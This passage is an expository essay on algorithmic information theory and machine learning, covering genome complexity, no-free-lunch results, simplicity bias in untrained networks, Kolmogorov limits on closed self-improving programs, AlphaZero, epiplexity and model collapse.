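The genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. An adult brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and something like 100 trillion connections. Identifying one neuron takes about 36 bits, so a list giving the target of every connection would fill about 450 TB, some 600,000 times the size of the genome. The genome can only specify general rules for how neurons grow, connect and change with experience. In this respect it resembles a training program, and the adult brain resembles the trained weights.

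But the genome's limit of 750 MB is more than 2,000 times the size of nanochat's code, which leaves room for far more built-in knowledge than a training script contains. A foal, for example, can stand and walk within hours of birth, with little time to learn how. Over hundreds of millions of years, natural selection kept the changes that worked, as the speedrun did, and the genome can store knowledge about the world gained in this way. The comparison therefore doesn't support the idea that people begin as blank as a network with random weights.

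A genome does nothing without a living cell to read it, just as a Python script does nothing without an interpreter. A human embryo also needs a womb. Cells and wombs are much the same for everyone, so they are comparable to the interpreter and don't explain why one adult knows more than another.

Part of an educated adult's complexity comes from culture, which the 750 MB figure for the genome doesn't include, just as the line count of a training program doesn't include the training text. Lillicrap and Kording cite estimates that people know about 30,000 categories of object and more than a megabyte of information about their own language. Much of this reaches a child after other people have sorted it. Parents simplify their speech, while schools choose and order the lessons and correct mistakes. In AI terms, this is data filtering and feedback. Earlier generations also found out by experiment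 which lessons work.

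## Why do short learning programs work if simple sequences can defeat them?

Short learning programs work because the data they are used on is much easier to predict than the sequences in Legg's proof. A predictor belongs to P_n only if it learns every sequence of complexity n or less, so one contrived exception rules it out. A program that forecasts rainfall only has to predict rainfall. Its diagonal sequence is built by running the program and taking the opposite of each forecast, and rainfall isn't generated that way.

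A learner still needs data that contains patterns, and it has to find them in a realistic amount of time, which is the harder part. The short predictor of Lemma 6.2 learns anything a physical computer could keep generating, but it takes an astronomical amount of time to make each guess.

### Learning needs data with patterns

In the 1990s several researchers proved "no free lunch" theorems, showing that no learning algorithm beats any other on average over all possible problems. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a simple version, which assumes that every way of labelling a finite set of items, such as images of a certain size, is equally likely. With two possible labels, any algorithm then gets half the unseen items wrong on average, however many labelled examples it studies, because the examples leave both labels equally likely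 for the next item. They point out that on this assumption, a thousand years of blue skies would give no reason to expect a blue sky tomorrow.

Almost all of these labellings have no short description, so the average is mostly over noise. Lattimore and Hutter use Solomonoff's weighting instead, which makes simple labellings more likely, and prove that some algorithm then does better than chance. The advantage in their proof comes entirely from a rule that guesses 1 for the remaining items if every label so far has been 1. They call the result "extremely weak" and doubt that even the best algorithm would do well without good training examples.

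*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024, first released in 2023) proves a version of the no free lunch theorem that applies to a single model. If labels are random, a classifier that takes a million bits to describe can almost certainly save no more than about a million bits in encoding them. Over a billion labels, that is about a thousandth of a bit per label, out of the 3.3 bits needed to encode a choice among ten. But when Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the real labels of image collections and data tables, the compressed labels for most of the tables were far smaller than the plain list, even counting the network and the decompression code.

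A simple classifier also comes with a guarantee. Suppose it has a description of K bits and makes errors on a fraction r of its n training examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new examples from the same source is at most

r + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

For a 10,000-bit classifier, a million examples and δ = 1%, the second term is about 0.06, so the error rate on new examples is at most six percentage points higher than on the old ones. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula, so a huge network can have a good guarantee if it compresses well. The guarantee requires the new examples to come from the same source as the old ones, and a diagonal sequence violates that condition.

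Goldblum and colleagues tested a small network designed for pictures on tables of data, including records of airline delays. They turned each row into an image with one pixel per column. Neighbouring pixels in these images have no particular relation to each other, so the network's built-in assumptions about pictures were useless. The network still predicted well, and the guarantee calculated from its compressed size accounted for most of its accuracy.

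### Networks lean towards simple sequences before any training

A learner can use patterns in the data only if it favours simple explanations over complicated ones. Goldblum and colleagues tested whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has this bias. They wrote number sequences using small formulas built from the number 2, the position i, addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, the formula (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15, ... They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest code for a formula that produces it. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this could be measured exactly, because they could list every small formula.

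The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the sequence's complexity rose, much as under Solomonoff's weighting. The largest version, with 175 billion weights, assigned simple sequences more probability than much smaller versions did. But GPT-3 was trained on a great deal of text in which simple number sequences are common, so it could have learned this tendency from the data.

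They therefore repeated the test on GPT-2 networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. Each network generated ten symbols using only two tokens, and they counted how often each sequence appeared. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of its repeating block, which is 1 for 0000000000 and 2 for 0101010101. Fair coin flips would produce each of the 1,024 possible sequences equally often. The untrained networks produced simple sequences exponentially more often than complex ones, and this bias was even stronger in GPT-2 with its trained weights. The untrained networks could also predict the next symbol when the sequence was simple.

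In a second test, they generated 100,000 sequences of 100 symbols from each kind of network. Both kinds produced sequences less complex on average than random ones. With so many samples, even a small difference would show up, so this test shows that the networks favor simpler sequences but gives little information about how strongly.

A tendency to repeat short blocks is also much weaker than the ability to discover a rule such as the one for prime numbers. The experiments show that a network starts with a mild form of a useful bias, and that training on structured text strengthens it. Goldblum and colleagues add that in 2018 Guillermo Valle-Pérez and co-authors found a similar bias in networks that sort items into classes.

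It is less clear how much of this depends on gradient descent, which sets the weights in small downhill steps. Goldblum and colleagues argue that the architecture matters more, because simple solutions occupy more of the space of possible weights. They cite experiments in which networks trained without gradients still generalised well.

### Training on the outputs of random programs

If untrained networks favour simple sequences only slightly, one way to strengthen that preference is to train them on sequences generated by simple programs. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). A universal computer that runs coin flips as its program outputs sequences with exactly the probabilities that Solomonoff's method uses. A network that learned to predict these sequences perfectly would therefore make Solomonoff's predictions.

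Because some programs run forever and others write endless sequences, Grau-Moya and colleagues stopped programs after 1,000 steps, gave them 200 memory cells and kept at most 256 symbols of output. They wrote the programs in a tiny language with seven instructions. Most random programs do nothing interesting, so they changed the odds of drawing each instruction, which raised the yield of interesting programs 137-fold. They also proved that the theory still holds after such changes, as long as every program keeps some chance of being drawn.

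Each network trained on 64 million sequences, in 500,000 steps of 128 sequences each. Larger networks predicted better. All of them beat a benchmark calculated from a shortened version of the program that generated each sequence. The networks never saw these programs, but Grau-Moya and colleagues call the benchmark loose. Predictions were worse for sequences generated by longer programs.

The test of general ability was whether this training helped on other tasks. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, were slightly more accurate than random guessing on 15 tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. In a separate experiment, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on sequences in which the odds of the next bit depend on a varying number of earlier bits. The best possible predictor for these sequences is known, and the largest Transformer matched it.

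Transformers trained directly on either kind of data failed when the test sequences were 1,024 symbols long, four times the length used in training. LSTMs, an older type of network, did better on the longer sequences of bits. Legg's definition concerns what a predictor does on endless sequences, so a network that fails soon after its training length is a poor candidate for universal prediction.

Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that their method converges on Solomonoff's predictions, but only with unlimited data, a network large enough to represent the answer, and a training method that finds it. They call these assumptions unrealistic and say they cannot guarantee that their networks are universal. They also explain why web text is better training data for a practical model. A random program has a negligible chance of writing a chess engine or the works of Shakespeare, whereas people write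 about the things that people want predicted.

### How many settings of the weights do the same job?

Some researchers think that ordinary deep learning already does something close to what Grau-Moya and colleagues were trying to achieve. Lucius Bushnaq's *Proof idea* (2025) sketches an argument that training a network roughly approximates Solomonoff's method, restricted to programs with bounded length, running time and memory.

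If you choose a 1,000-bit program uniformly at random and a task needs only 100 of those bits, the other 900 can take any values. So 2⁹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs do the task, a fraction of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. For a task that needs 200 bits, the fraction is only 2⁻²⁰⁰. Choosing uniformly among long programs therefore favours simple behaviour without any explicit rule to do so.

Weights may work the same way. If a function needs only some of a network's weights, the rest can vary without changing what the network computes, so a larger share of all possible settings produces that function. A learner that starts with every setting equally likely and updates by Bayes' rule will therefore favour simple functions. On this account, gradient descent approximates that learner with less computation.

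Bushnaq proved part of this in September 2025. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, considers a learner that averages the predictions of all settings of a network's weights, giving more influence to those that have predicted well. Pick any setting w, and let 2⁻ᶜ be the share of settings whose predictions stay within ε bits of w's on every possible input. Then over N examples

learner's total loss ≤ w's total loss + C + Nε.

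For example, suppose w would lose 200,000 bits on a million examples, and one setting in 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ behaves like w to within 0.001 bits per example. The learner then loses at most 251,000 bits, because these settings start with a 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ share of the average, and the average gives the data at least as much probability as they contribute.

Unlike the guarantee for simple classifiers, this one holds even when new examples don't resemble old ones. Bushnaq's example is a network that learns to recognise animals from outdoor photographs and then has to recognise them indoors. But the formula limits only the total loss, so the learner could still do badly just after the change. The formula also helps only if some setting w does well on both kinds of photograph.

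Bushnaq needs two more claims to turn this into an approximation of Solomonoff's method, and he leaves both as conjectures. The first is that learning over programs does nearly as well as learning over a network's weights. He thinks something like this is true, since a program can simulate a network. The second is that learning over weights does nearly as well as learning over programs. He says this is probably false for arbitrary architectures, because his definition of a network covers any family of functions with adjustable numbers, including polynomials, which cannot run programs.

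He had expected the second conjecture to hold for Transformers that write out intermediate steps, because these can simulate a computer with limited memory, but the proof was harder than he thought. Weights that the simulation doesn't use must have no effect, whatever their values. In his constructions, this requirement means that each bit of program length adds more than one bit of loss. If the factor were 10, a 1,000-bit program would add up to 10,000 bits of loss before the learner caught up.

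A commenter on *Proof idea* raised a different doubt, arguing that Bayesian learning on a network does not automatically bring in Kolmogorov complexity. Solomonoff's method favours simple programs because he gave them higher prior probability, and the usual error guarantee holds for any prior. The commenter added that when a network's weights are continuous, the prior affects only a fixed term in the error, while the main term grows with the data. The size of the main term depends on the learning coefficient, which measures how fast the share of weight settings that fit well shrinks as you demand a closer fit.

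Bushnaq replied that the architecture itself favors simple programs, because shorter programs leave more weights free. The commenter accepted this but pointed out that it gives only an upper limit on the learning coefficient, which could be far lower than the program's complexity. Bushnaq agreed that he had been misleading when he described the two as roughly the same.

Even a complete proof would apply only to a learner that averages over all settings, which nobody can run on a large network. Gradient descent starts at one setting and moves in small steps. Bushnaq mentions parity as a problem where this difference matters. Suppose each input is 100 random bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in 50 particular positions are 1. The rule takes at most 100 bits to store, and school algebra can recover the positions from little more than 100 examples. But a guess with 49 of the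 50 positions right agrees with the labels only half the time, no better than a guess with none right, so gradient descent gets almost no signal about which way to move.

### Short keys make unpredictable data

The output of a cryptographic generator is hard for every feasible learner to predict, because no efficient test can tell it from coin flips. Parity, by contrast, is hard for one way of learning, and the diagonal sequence defeats only the predictor it was built for. The generator's output is still simple. With a 256-bit key, a million bits of output have a complexity of 256 bits plus the length of the generator's code, which is a few thousand bits at most. Computers produce data like this whenever they encrypt a file or a web page.

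Let D be the distribution of the generator's n-bit outputs over all keys, and let U be the uniform distribution, under which every string is equally likely. The two are far apart, since KL(D‖U) equals n minus the key length, or 999,744 bits in the example. Fortnow proved that if an efficiently computable model μ predicts D at least as well as U does, so that KL(D‖μ) ≤ KL(D‖U), then KL(U‖μ) is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1/nᶜ for every c. So any efficient model that does at least as well as coin flips, including the best one, is almost the same as coin flips.

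The proof turns the model into a test for the generator. For each string x, calculate how many more bits the model needs to encode x than the n bits that coin flips need:

f(x) = log₂(1/μ(x)) − n.

On the generator's output, f averages zero or less, because the model does at least as well as uniform guessing. On real coin flips, it averages KL(U‖μ), which can't be negative. If the second average were noticeably above the first, anyone could use f to tell the generator's output from coin flips, which is impossible by definition. So KL(U‖μ) must be almost zero.

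The argument requires that the model never give a string too small a probability, since one such string could dominate the average. Language models meet this condition because their scores are limited in size and their last step turns those scores into probabilities that are never exactly zero. Even without this condition, μ is close to uniform in a weaker sense, as Fortnow shows. Storing one key in the weights doesn't help, because D covers all the keys and a stored key is right once in 2²⁵⁶ times. The theorem assumes that cryptographic generators exist, which nearly all experts believe but nobody has proved.

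### Why a model that gives probabilities loses little

A predictor that must name the next bit is wrong about half the time on encrypted data. Under Legg's definition it never learns the sequence, and anything else it predicts correctly doesn't count. A model that gives probabilities can assign 50% to each value and lose one bit per symbol, the same as storing the data uncompressed. Only someone with the key could do better. An overconfident model that gave 99% to guesses that were right half the time would lose about 3.3 bits per symbol.

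Real data contains both predictable and unpredictable parts. Suppose 1% of the bits in a collection of text come from encrypted strings. A good model loses one bit on each of those and predicts the other 99% as well as it would without them. Fortnow attributes machine learning's power to this use of probabilities where a pattern is too complex to compute. He compares it to the Internet, whose protocols are robust partly because they do not guarantee that every message will arrive.

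The theorem describes the best efficient model, which training may have no feasible way to find. Fortnow gives an example based on AES, a standard cipher that scrambles blocks of 128 bits. The data consists of pairs, each a scrambled block followed by the original random block, all with the same key. A model with the key in its weights can unscramble the first block and predict the second perfectly, so it needs 128 bits to encode each pair, while a model without the key needs 256. The model with the key is small and fast, but a training method that could find it from examples would have broken the cipher.

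### Opponents with a copy of the model

People, unlike the weather, can react to predictions about them. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and the first wins if the sides match. Suppose the first player is a model that always makes the same choice in the same situation, and the second has a copy of it. The second player can run the copy to see which side the model will show, then show the other side and win every round. The second player's moves are the diagonal sequence in practice, and producing them takes hardly any more computation than the model itself uses. Anyone can get a copy of a model whose weights are public.

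The model can limit its losses by using random numbers that its opponent can't see. If it shows heads at random half the time, the opponent gains nothing from having a copy of the model and wins only half the rounds. If the model shows heads 90% of the time, an opponent who knows this always shows tails and wins 90% of the rounds.

The opponent's copy also has to be up to date. If the developers replace the model with a new one that contains the old version, and the opponent still relies on the old copy, the new model can win every round by running the old version and showing the opposite side from the one it picks. A model that keeps changing is therefore harder to defeat, though a fresh copy would defeat it again.

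### Can large data sets mislead every learner?

One result seems to bring back the pessimistic conclusion even without an opponent. In *A Simplicity Bubble Problem in Formal-Theoretic Learning Systems*, Abrahão, Zenil and colleagues (2021) assume, as Solomonoff did, that simple data sets are more likely than complex ones, and ask whether that is enough to make learning safe. They call a data set deceiving if the learning algorithm produces a model from it that passes all its tests, including those on held-out data, but fails on new data. The best model for the old and new data together is too complex to work out from the old data, the algorithm and the model it found.

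They prove that for every learning algorithm there is a size beyond which a deceiver is at least as likely as any other single data set, up to a constant factor that depends on the algorithm. They conclude that very large data sets can trap a learner in a "simplicity bubble", where it settles on a simple model and cannot discover the complex truth. They think the field should move from statistical methods towards ones based on algorithmic information theory.

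The theorem compares a deceptive data set with only one other, and there are a vast number of others, so it does not mean that most large data sets are deceptive. The deception also consists of new data containing information that the old data lacked. If a long run of coin flips followed a billion 0s, for example, no learner could have predicted the switch.

The theorem takes effect at data sets of size BB(m), where m is the complexity of a complete deceiving data set minus an amount that depends on the learning algorithm. The Busy Beaver function BB(m) is the largest number that any program of m bits can print before it halts. Deceivers do well in the comparison because no data set larger than BB(m) can be much simpler than they are. If a program much shorter than m bits could print such a data set, a slightly longer program, still within m bits, could count the items and print a number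 larger than BB(m), which is impossible by definition. Every data set of that size is therefore at most about as likely as the deceiver, and most are far more complex and far less likely.

BB grows faster than any function that a program can compute. The seven-character Python expression `9**9**9` equals a number with about 370 million digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. BB(m) is already larger than `9**9**9` when m is a couple of hundred bits.

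## Can a program become a better predictor without outside data?

A program can become a much better predictor without outside data, but a short proof shows that its Kolmogorov complexity can hardly increase. The improvement comes from computation, which Kolmogorov complexity does not measure. AlphaZero is a clear example.

### Why rewriting adds almost no complexity

Let p₀ be a closed program, meaning that it receives no information from outside after it starts. It writes a successor p₁, which writes p₂, and so on. To describe pₜ, you need only the text of p₀, the number t, and a fixed instruction to run the current program and replace it with its output t times. With t written in Legg's encoding, this gives

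K(pₜ) ≤ K(p₀) + log₂ t + 2 log₂ log₂ t + c.

A million rewrites therefore add about 30 bits, apart from the constant. One rewrite a second since the Big Bang would add about 71 bits, or nine bytes.

K(p₀) has to cover the whole text of the starting program, not only the predictions it makes. A program could contain a compressed encyclopedia but not use it until its tenth rewrite. Its predictions would then suddenly become far more complex, even though the information was there from the start.

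People often simplify the limit to the claim that a machine cannot output a machine more complex than itself. Peter de Blanc showed in 2008 on SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI, that this is not quite true. Suppose a machine outputs a copy of itself with the model number raised by one, and each copy does the same. The copies all differ, and only finitely many machines are no more complex than the first, so some machine in the sequence must output one more complex than itself. In reply, McCabe (2008) accepts the argument but thinks it misses the point. The growth comes only from the model number, which is what the log t term measures. Even that term is often an overestimate. For 10¹⁰⁰ rewrites the formula allows 350 bits, but `10**100` takes seven characters, or 56 bits.

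Since a predictor in P_n must have a complexity of at least about n, the bound also limits what a closed program can learn. If a seed is one megabyte long, none of its first million descendants can learn every sequence of complexity up to n when n exceeds eight million bits by more than a small constant. True random numbers would raise this limit, but they are a kind of outside information and need not make the predictor any stronger.

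### Mahoney's model of self-improvement

Matt Mahoney, who runs the text compression benchmark, asked the SL4 mailing list for a simulation in which agents make themselves more intelligent without an outside test to select the better ones (*Is there a model for RSI?*, 2008; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Among the arguments against this possibility, he listed the complexity limit and the idea that an agent able to reliably produce or test a smarter agent would already be that smart.

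He proposed his own model that September. In this model, as Yampolskiy explains in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, a goal is a function G that gives every number a score. A program P receives a number t and has t steps to output another number. P has the goal G if the score of its output never falls as t grows and always eventually rises again. Roughly, Q improves on P if both have the goal and Q scores higher. A program is self-improving if, on a special input, it outputs a program that improves on it, which outputs a further improvement, and so on forever.

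A very simple program meets this definition. Let the score of a number be the number itself, and let program *i* output *i* × t. On the special input, it outputs program *i* + 1. Once t is large enough for a program to finish, it scores higher than the one before, but only *i* has changed. Mahoney called his own example "rather trivial". He proved that the complexity of the nth program in such a sequence grows no faster than log n, in line with the bound above. Yampolskiy infers that self-improving systems could gain very little knowledge in practice, even if they are possible in theory.

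Another member of the list, Denis (2008), objected that self-rewriting is an illusion, because nothing separates a program from its data. His example was the standard program for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which you move a stack of discs from one peg to another. The program keeps a changing list of moves still to make. You could call that list a program that rewrites itself, but the code that manages it never changes. Mahoney agreed that his definitions could not distinguish a self-rewriting program from an ordinary one whose output improves when it runs for longer.

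Without outside information, a self-improving program can achieve only what a fixed program could achieve with more computation, though that may still be a great deal. Mahoney suggested reserving the term "self-improvement" for systems that use no information beyond what they had at the start. He therefore excluded evolution, human education and machine learning.

Yampolskiy also offers a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program R cannot solve some problem. If R rewrote its code and the new version solved the problem, the rewriting would be part of R's method, so R could solve the problem after all. The proof works only if "cannot solve" means that R would fail however long it ran. By that definition, a program that would play excellent chess after a month of training counts as able to do so before the training starts.

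### Troynikov's argument

Anton Troynikov argued that a program cannot improve itself, in a Twitter thread that *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes at length. He defines intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions about the world from the available information. He argues that a more intelligent program must express more of the world's complexity, so it must be more complex. A self-improving program would therefore have to write a successor more complex than itself, which he says no program can do.

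The last step is true up to a small correction, but the step from better predictions to greater complexity is wrong. Suppose you reverse a million randomly chosen forecasts from a good weather forecaster. The new forecaster is worse, but about a million bits more complex. *Contra Anton* makes the same point about reasoners in general, noting that it takes information to describe their particular mistakes. One commenter compares two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. The first stores a hundred measured positions and draws straight lines between them. The second, which is shorter and more accurate, stores the ball's starting position, its velocity and the Moon's gravity, and calculates a parabola.

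Another commenter defends Troynikov by supposing that the first program is the shortest one that predicts as well as it does. Any better predictor then has to be at least as long, because it also predicts at least as well as the first. But it can be the same length. If the first program tries `10**3` possibilities before each guess and an otherwise identical successor tries `10**9`, the two have the same number of characters. Others in the same discussion point out that the first program is also unlikely to be the shortest at its level, because people don't write programs that way. Any program longer than necessary can have a successor that is both simpler and better.

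Troynikov's argument also leaves out running time. A program that finds a faster way to make the same predictions is more useful when time is limited, although its complexity may not have changed. Similarly, McCabe notes that a billion PCs are not much more complex than one PC, though together they can do far more.

A weaker reply is that the argument would also rule out evolution and children's learning. Troynikov could answer that neither is a closed system, since a child takes in information all day and natural selection adds information about the environment to the genome.

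His argument is partly true. If someone flips a coin out of sight, a program can't find out how it landed by rewriting itself. How much this matters depends on how much of the world, like the coin flip, can't be worked out without new data.

### A 400-bit civilisation

Eliezer Yudkowsky answers a similar argument in *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008). He accepts that a closed system cannot gain Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose a program simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms, one estimate of how many have ever lived on Earth, and prints the winner. However intricate the winner is, its Kolmogorov complexity is no greater than the length of the program.

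He denies that this limits what the system can do. He imagines a 400-bit program that, with unlimited time and memory, simulates a universe in which life evolves and builds a vast civilisation that studies mathematics for trillions of years. The whole civilisation, including its libraries, has a complexity of 400 bits. One human brain is far more complex, because specifying that particular brain takes much more information, but the civilisation would be much better at mathematics. He dismisses the idea that a system must be as smart as anything it builds, comparing it to the claim that "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist".

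The civilisation would still have limits of the kind Legg's theorem describes. It would have no idea what some other 400-bit programs do. But Yudkowsky points out that most programs never approach such limits. A solver with 500 internal states might in principle work out which programs of up to about 500 states eventually halt. He would be astonished to find one that could do so for programs of up to 50 states.

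He also doubts that observation helps much with mathematics. With enough memory, a closed program could list every experience it could have in a given number of steps, along with its reaction to each, so actually having one of those experiences would not lead it to a proof it couldn't have found alone.

He concedes that a closed mind should not be able to do more mathematics than the imagined civilisation, so it could not, for example, work out the Busy Beaver number for programs with 100 states. He also concedes that a mind has to look at the actual stars to find out where in the universe it is.

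The second concession is larger than it sounds, because facts about where you are include almost everything particular to Earth. Yudkowsky estimates that in a universe containing every branch of quantum physics, picking out Earth would take about as much information as listing the positions of its atoms. English spelling, the dates of battles and the plots of novels are facts of this kind, and they make up much of what a language model learns. A closed program might rediscover calculus, but it could not learn these facts.

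His example also assumes unlimited computing power, and he acknowledges that a closed mind running on a laptop would be much more limited. The example shows that complexity does not rule out great mathematical ability in a closed program, but it does not show how much of that ability a real computer could reach.

Mahoney's *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement* cites Legg's proof and tentatively puts the minimum complexity of a self-improving system at that of its hardware or programming language plus that of a model of its environment. The complexity of that model is unknown.

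### AlphaZero after one game and after 10²⁰

AlphaZero shows that a real closed program can improve enormously. It starts with the rules of a game and a network with random weights. For any position, the network gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win, and a search uses both to look ahead. The program plays against itself, and after each batch of games, training pushes the network towards the moves the search preferred and the results of the games. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

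Suppose one copy of the program stops after one game and another after 10²⁰ games. Their code differs only in that the first has `1` where the second has `10**20`, which is five characters, or 40 bits, longer. If the random numbers come from a short seed, the two trained networks have almost the same complexity. Each network's weights fill many megabytes, but their shortest description is no longer than the training code, the rules and the seed combined.

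The first network plays almost at random. The second would presumably be far better than any human player, though training it would take three million years at a million games a second. The actual AlphaZero became superhuman after thousands of hours on specialised chips, according to Finzi and colleagues. Someone with unlimited time would need only the code, because running it eventually produces the strong network, but anyone who wants a good move today needs the network itself.

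AlphaZero's success is consistent with Theorem 4.3. The theorem restricts programs that must learn every sequence up to some complexity, whereas AlphaZero learns one game at a time, and a network that plays superb chess may be unable to continue 011011011... Even perfect chess needs only a short program, though a very slow one.

Chess suits self-play because a few lines of code can tell which moves are legal and who has won. The program can therefore play as many games as it has time for and get a correct result for each. This doesn't work for predicting Hungarian newspapers, because no short program can check whether a Hungarian journalist would write a given sentence. Two copies of a program that had never seen Hungarian could not learn it by talking to each other, however long they talked.

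### Measuring the structure that computation creates

Kolmogorov complexity appears to imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, but Finzi and colleagues argue that this misses something important. In January 2026 (revised that March), they proposed epiplexity to measure what AlphaZero did learn.

Let X be a random dataset and T a time limit. Consider every program P that can calculate the probability of any dataset, and also generate random examples, within that limit. Find the one that minimises

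|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using its probabilities. The length of the winning program is the epiplexity of X. The second term, for the same program, is its time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure an observer with that much time can use, and the entropy measures what still looks random to that observer.

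The best program for predicting a million coin flips treats every bit as a fair coin. That program is tiny, so the epiplexity is close to zero and the entropy is a million bits. The output of a cryptographic generator is nearly the same in this respect. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for any reasonably fast observer, a million bits generated from a 256-bit key have almost a million bits of entropy, while their epiplexity stays near a small constant. Running the generator therefore creates much apparent randomness but no usable structure.

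Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks. Their rough estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final level, as in the earlier discussion of prequential coding. In their more rigorous method, requential coding, a teacher network trained on the real data generates random text, and a student network trains on that text. The sender transmits only the information needed to correct the student's predictions to match the teacher's, about KL(teacher‖student) bits per step. This gives an actual description of the student without encoding the accidental details of the original text. The rough estimate is usually several times larger, but the two methods tend to rank datasets similarly. The rigorous method takes two to ten times as long.

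The simplest experiment by Finzi and colleagues uses cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, so eight bits specify a rule, and there are 256 rules. The researchers started with random rows of 64 cells and applied a rule 48 times. They then trained language models to predict the final row from the first, using 100 million tokens for each rule.

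| Rule | What the rule produces | How the training loss behaves | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Repeating patterns | Quickly reaches its lowest level | Low |
| 30 | Apparent noise | Does not fall | Low |
| 54 | Moving patterns that collide | Keeps falling slowly | High |

The three generating programs differ by at most one byte and do the same amount of computation. Computation can therefore produce structure for a learner to find, but it can just as easily produce noise or trivial output.

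A second experiment with rule 54 shows why a learner might need more structure than the generator contains. One kind of model predicted the final row directly. As its computing budget grew, it learned more about the moving patterns and what happened when they collided, so the measured epiplexity rose. Another kind could write out the rows in between. Once it had enough computation for that, it probably learned the short rule itself, and the epiplexity suddenly fell. In the first kind of model, knowledge about collisions substituted for computing time, much as AlphaZero's weights do.

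A learner may also have to work backwards. In another test, Finzi and colleagues took random rows of 32 cells, applied rule 30 four times, and hid *h* of the starting cells from the model. Generating this data is easy, but predicting it well means working out the hidden cells from the part of the final row seen so far. The loss settled at *h* bits, the best possible, but the computation needed to reach it grew exponentially with *h*. Measured epiplexity also grew as the model had to infer more.

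The order of the data also affects epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues trained models on games from the chess site Lichess, putting either the moves or the final position first. Both versions contain the same information, but the models trained with the position first had higher epiplexity. They later did about as well at chess puzzles as the models trained with the moves first, and considerably better at judging which side was ahead.

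These results explain how synthetic data can help a learner even when it contains no new information in Kolmogorov's sense. They are weaker evidence that computation can create structure without limit. Finzi and colleagues think there is probably no fixed limit on how far the epiplexity of a program's output can exceed the program's length, but they have not proved it. They do prove that the epiplexity of some datasets grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of their size, which itself grows very slowly. They also stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure is useful for any particular task.

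### Why imitating yourself does not help

Hector Zenil (2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about language models in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*. The paper considers a series of models, each trained on a mixture of outside data and the previous model's output. Its first version claimed that the models must degenerate if the share of outside data, α, shrinks towards zero. Zenil took this to rule out the increasingly independent self-improvement that many predictions of superhuman AI assume.

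A later version, titled *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, corrects this as too strong. If each model learns its mixture perfectly, the error left after t rounds is the original error multiplied by

(1 − α₀)(1 − α₁)...(1 − αₜ₋₁).

If the outside share is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third, and so on, only 1% of the original error remains after 99 rounds, and the error keeps falling towards zero even though the share does too. If the shares are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. The outcome depends on the total influence of the outside data over all rounds, so the share in any one round does not determine it.

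Without outside data, perfect imitation only reproduces the previous model. Suppose a model has learned from 100 flips of a fair coin that 1 comes up 60% of the time. If its successor trains on an unlimited supply of flips generated by that model, the successor also gives 60%. If it trains on only 100 of them, it might give 57% or 66%, and there is no outside data to correct the estimate towards 50%. Eventually, by chance, one generation produces 100 identical flips, and every later model predicts that symbol with certainty. Zenil measures diversity by the chance that two draws from the model differ. In this example, it falls by 1% per generation on average, leaving 37% of the original after 100 generations.

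This is an exact result about repeated sampling, and Zenil does not extend it to neural networks in general. He also rejects as too strong the claim that every generation must lose at least some fixed amount of diversity, because a model with almost none left can lose almost none. He no longer presents his preferred method as an escape from the limits on information. The method lists very small programs and favours explanations that many of them produce, and he now says that it respects those limits but may find useful explanations sooner.

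Finzi and colleagues say that computation creates information. Zenil makes much the same point in different words, saying that the information was already there and computation makes it accessible. In his example, a single 1 is hidden in a list of 0s. If the list has 1,024 places, it contains 10 bits of information about where the 1 is. A program with time to read only half of the list learns 5.5 bits on average, and a program that reads all of it learns all 10, though the list itself doesn't change.

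Zenil argues that self-play avoids the degeneration in the coin example because the rules of the game decide who wins, whatever the network predicts. By his definition, AlphaZero's loop is therefore not closed. It is closed in the sense used for the complexity bound, because the rules are in the starting code and no information enters later. Both descriptions are right, because the complexity bound depends on whether information enters after the start, while the risk of degeneration depends on whether anything independent of the model's predictions corrects them.

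### What happens when models train on their own output

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as the decline in performance as developers train successive models on more and more AI-generated data. It cites a proof that keeping a high enough share of real data is critical for stability.

A reliable verifier can also prevent collapse. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) describes a network that learned to draw handwritten digits and then trained on its own drawings for 40 rounds. Without a filter, the digits degraded badly and became much less varied. When a separate verifier removed poor drawings in each round, the digits came out clearer. For linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data, the paper proves that filtering brings early gains, but in the long run the model moves towards the verifier's own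 estimate of that relationship. If the verifier is imperfect, the gains stop and may reverse.

*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) reviews earlier results showing that, under suitable conditions, a model can improve on its first estimate by training on its own predictions, even without a judge. This is consistent with Zenil's argument, because his identity result covers exact imitation, not learning that smooths or simplifies the predictions along the way.

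### Reasoning models that set their own exercises

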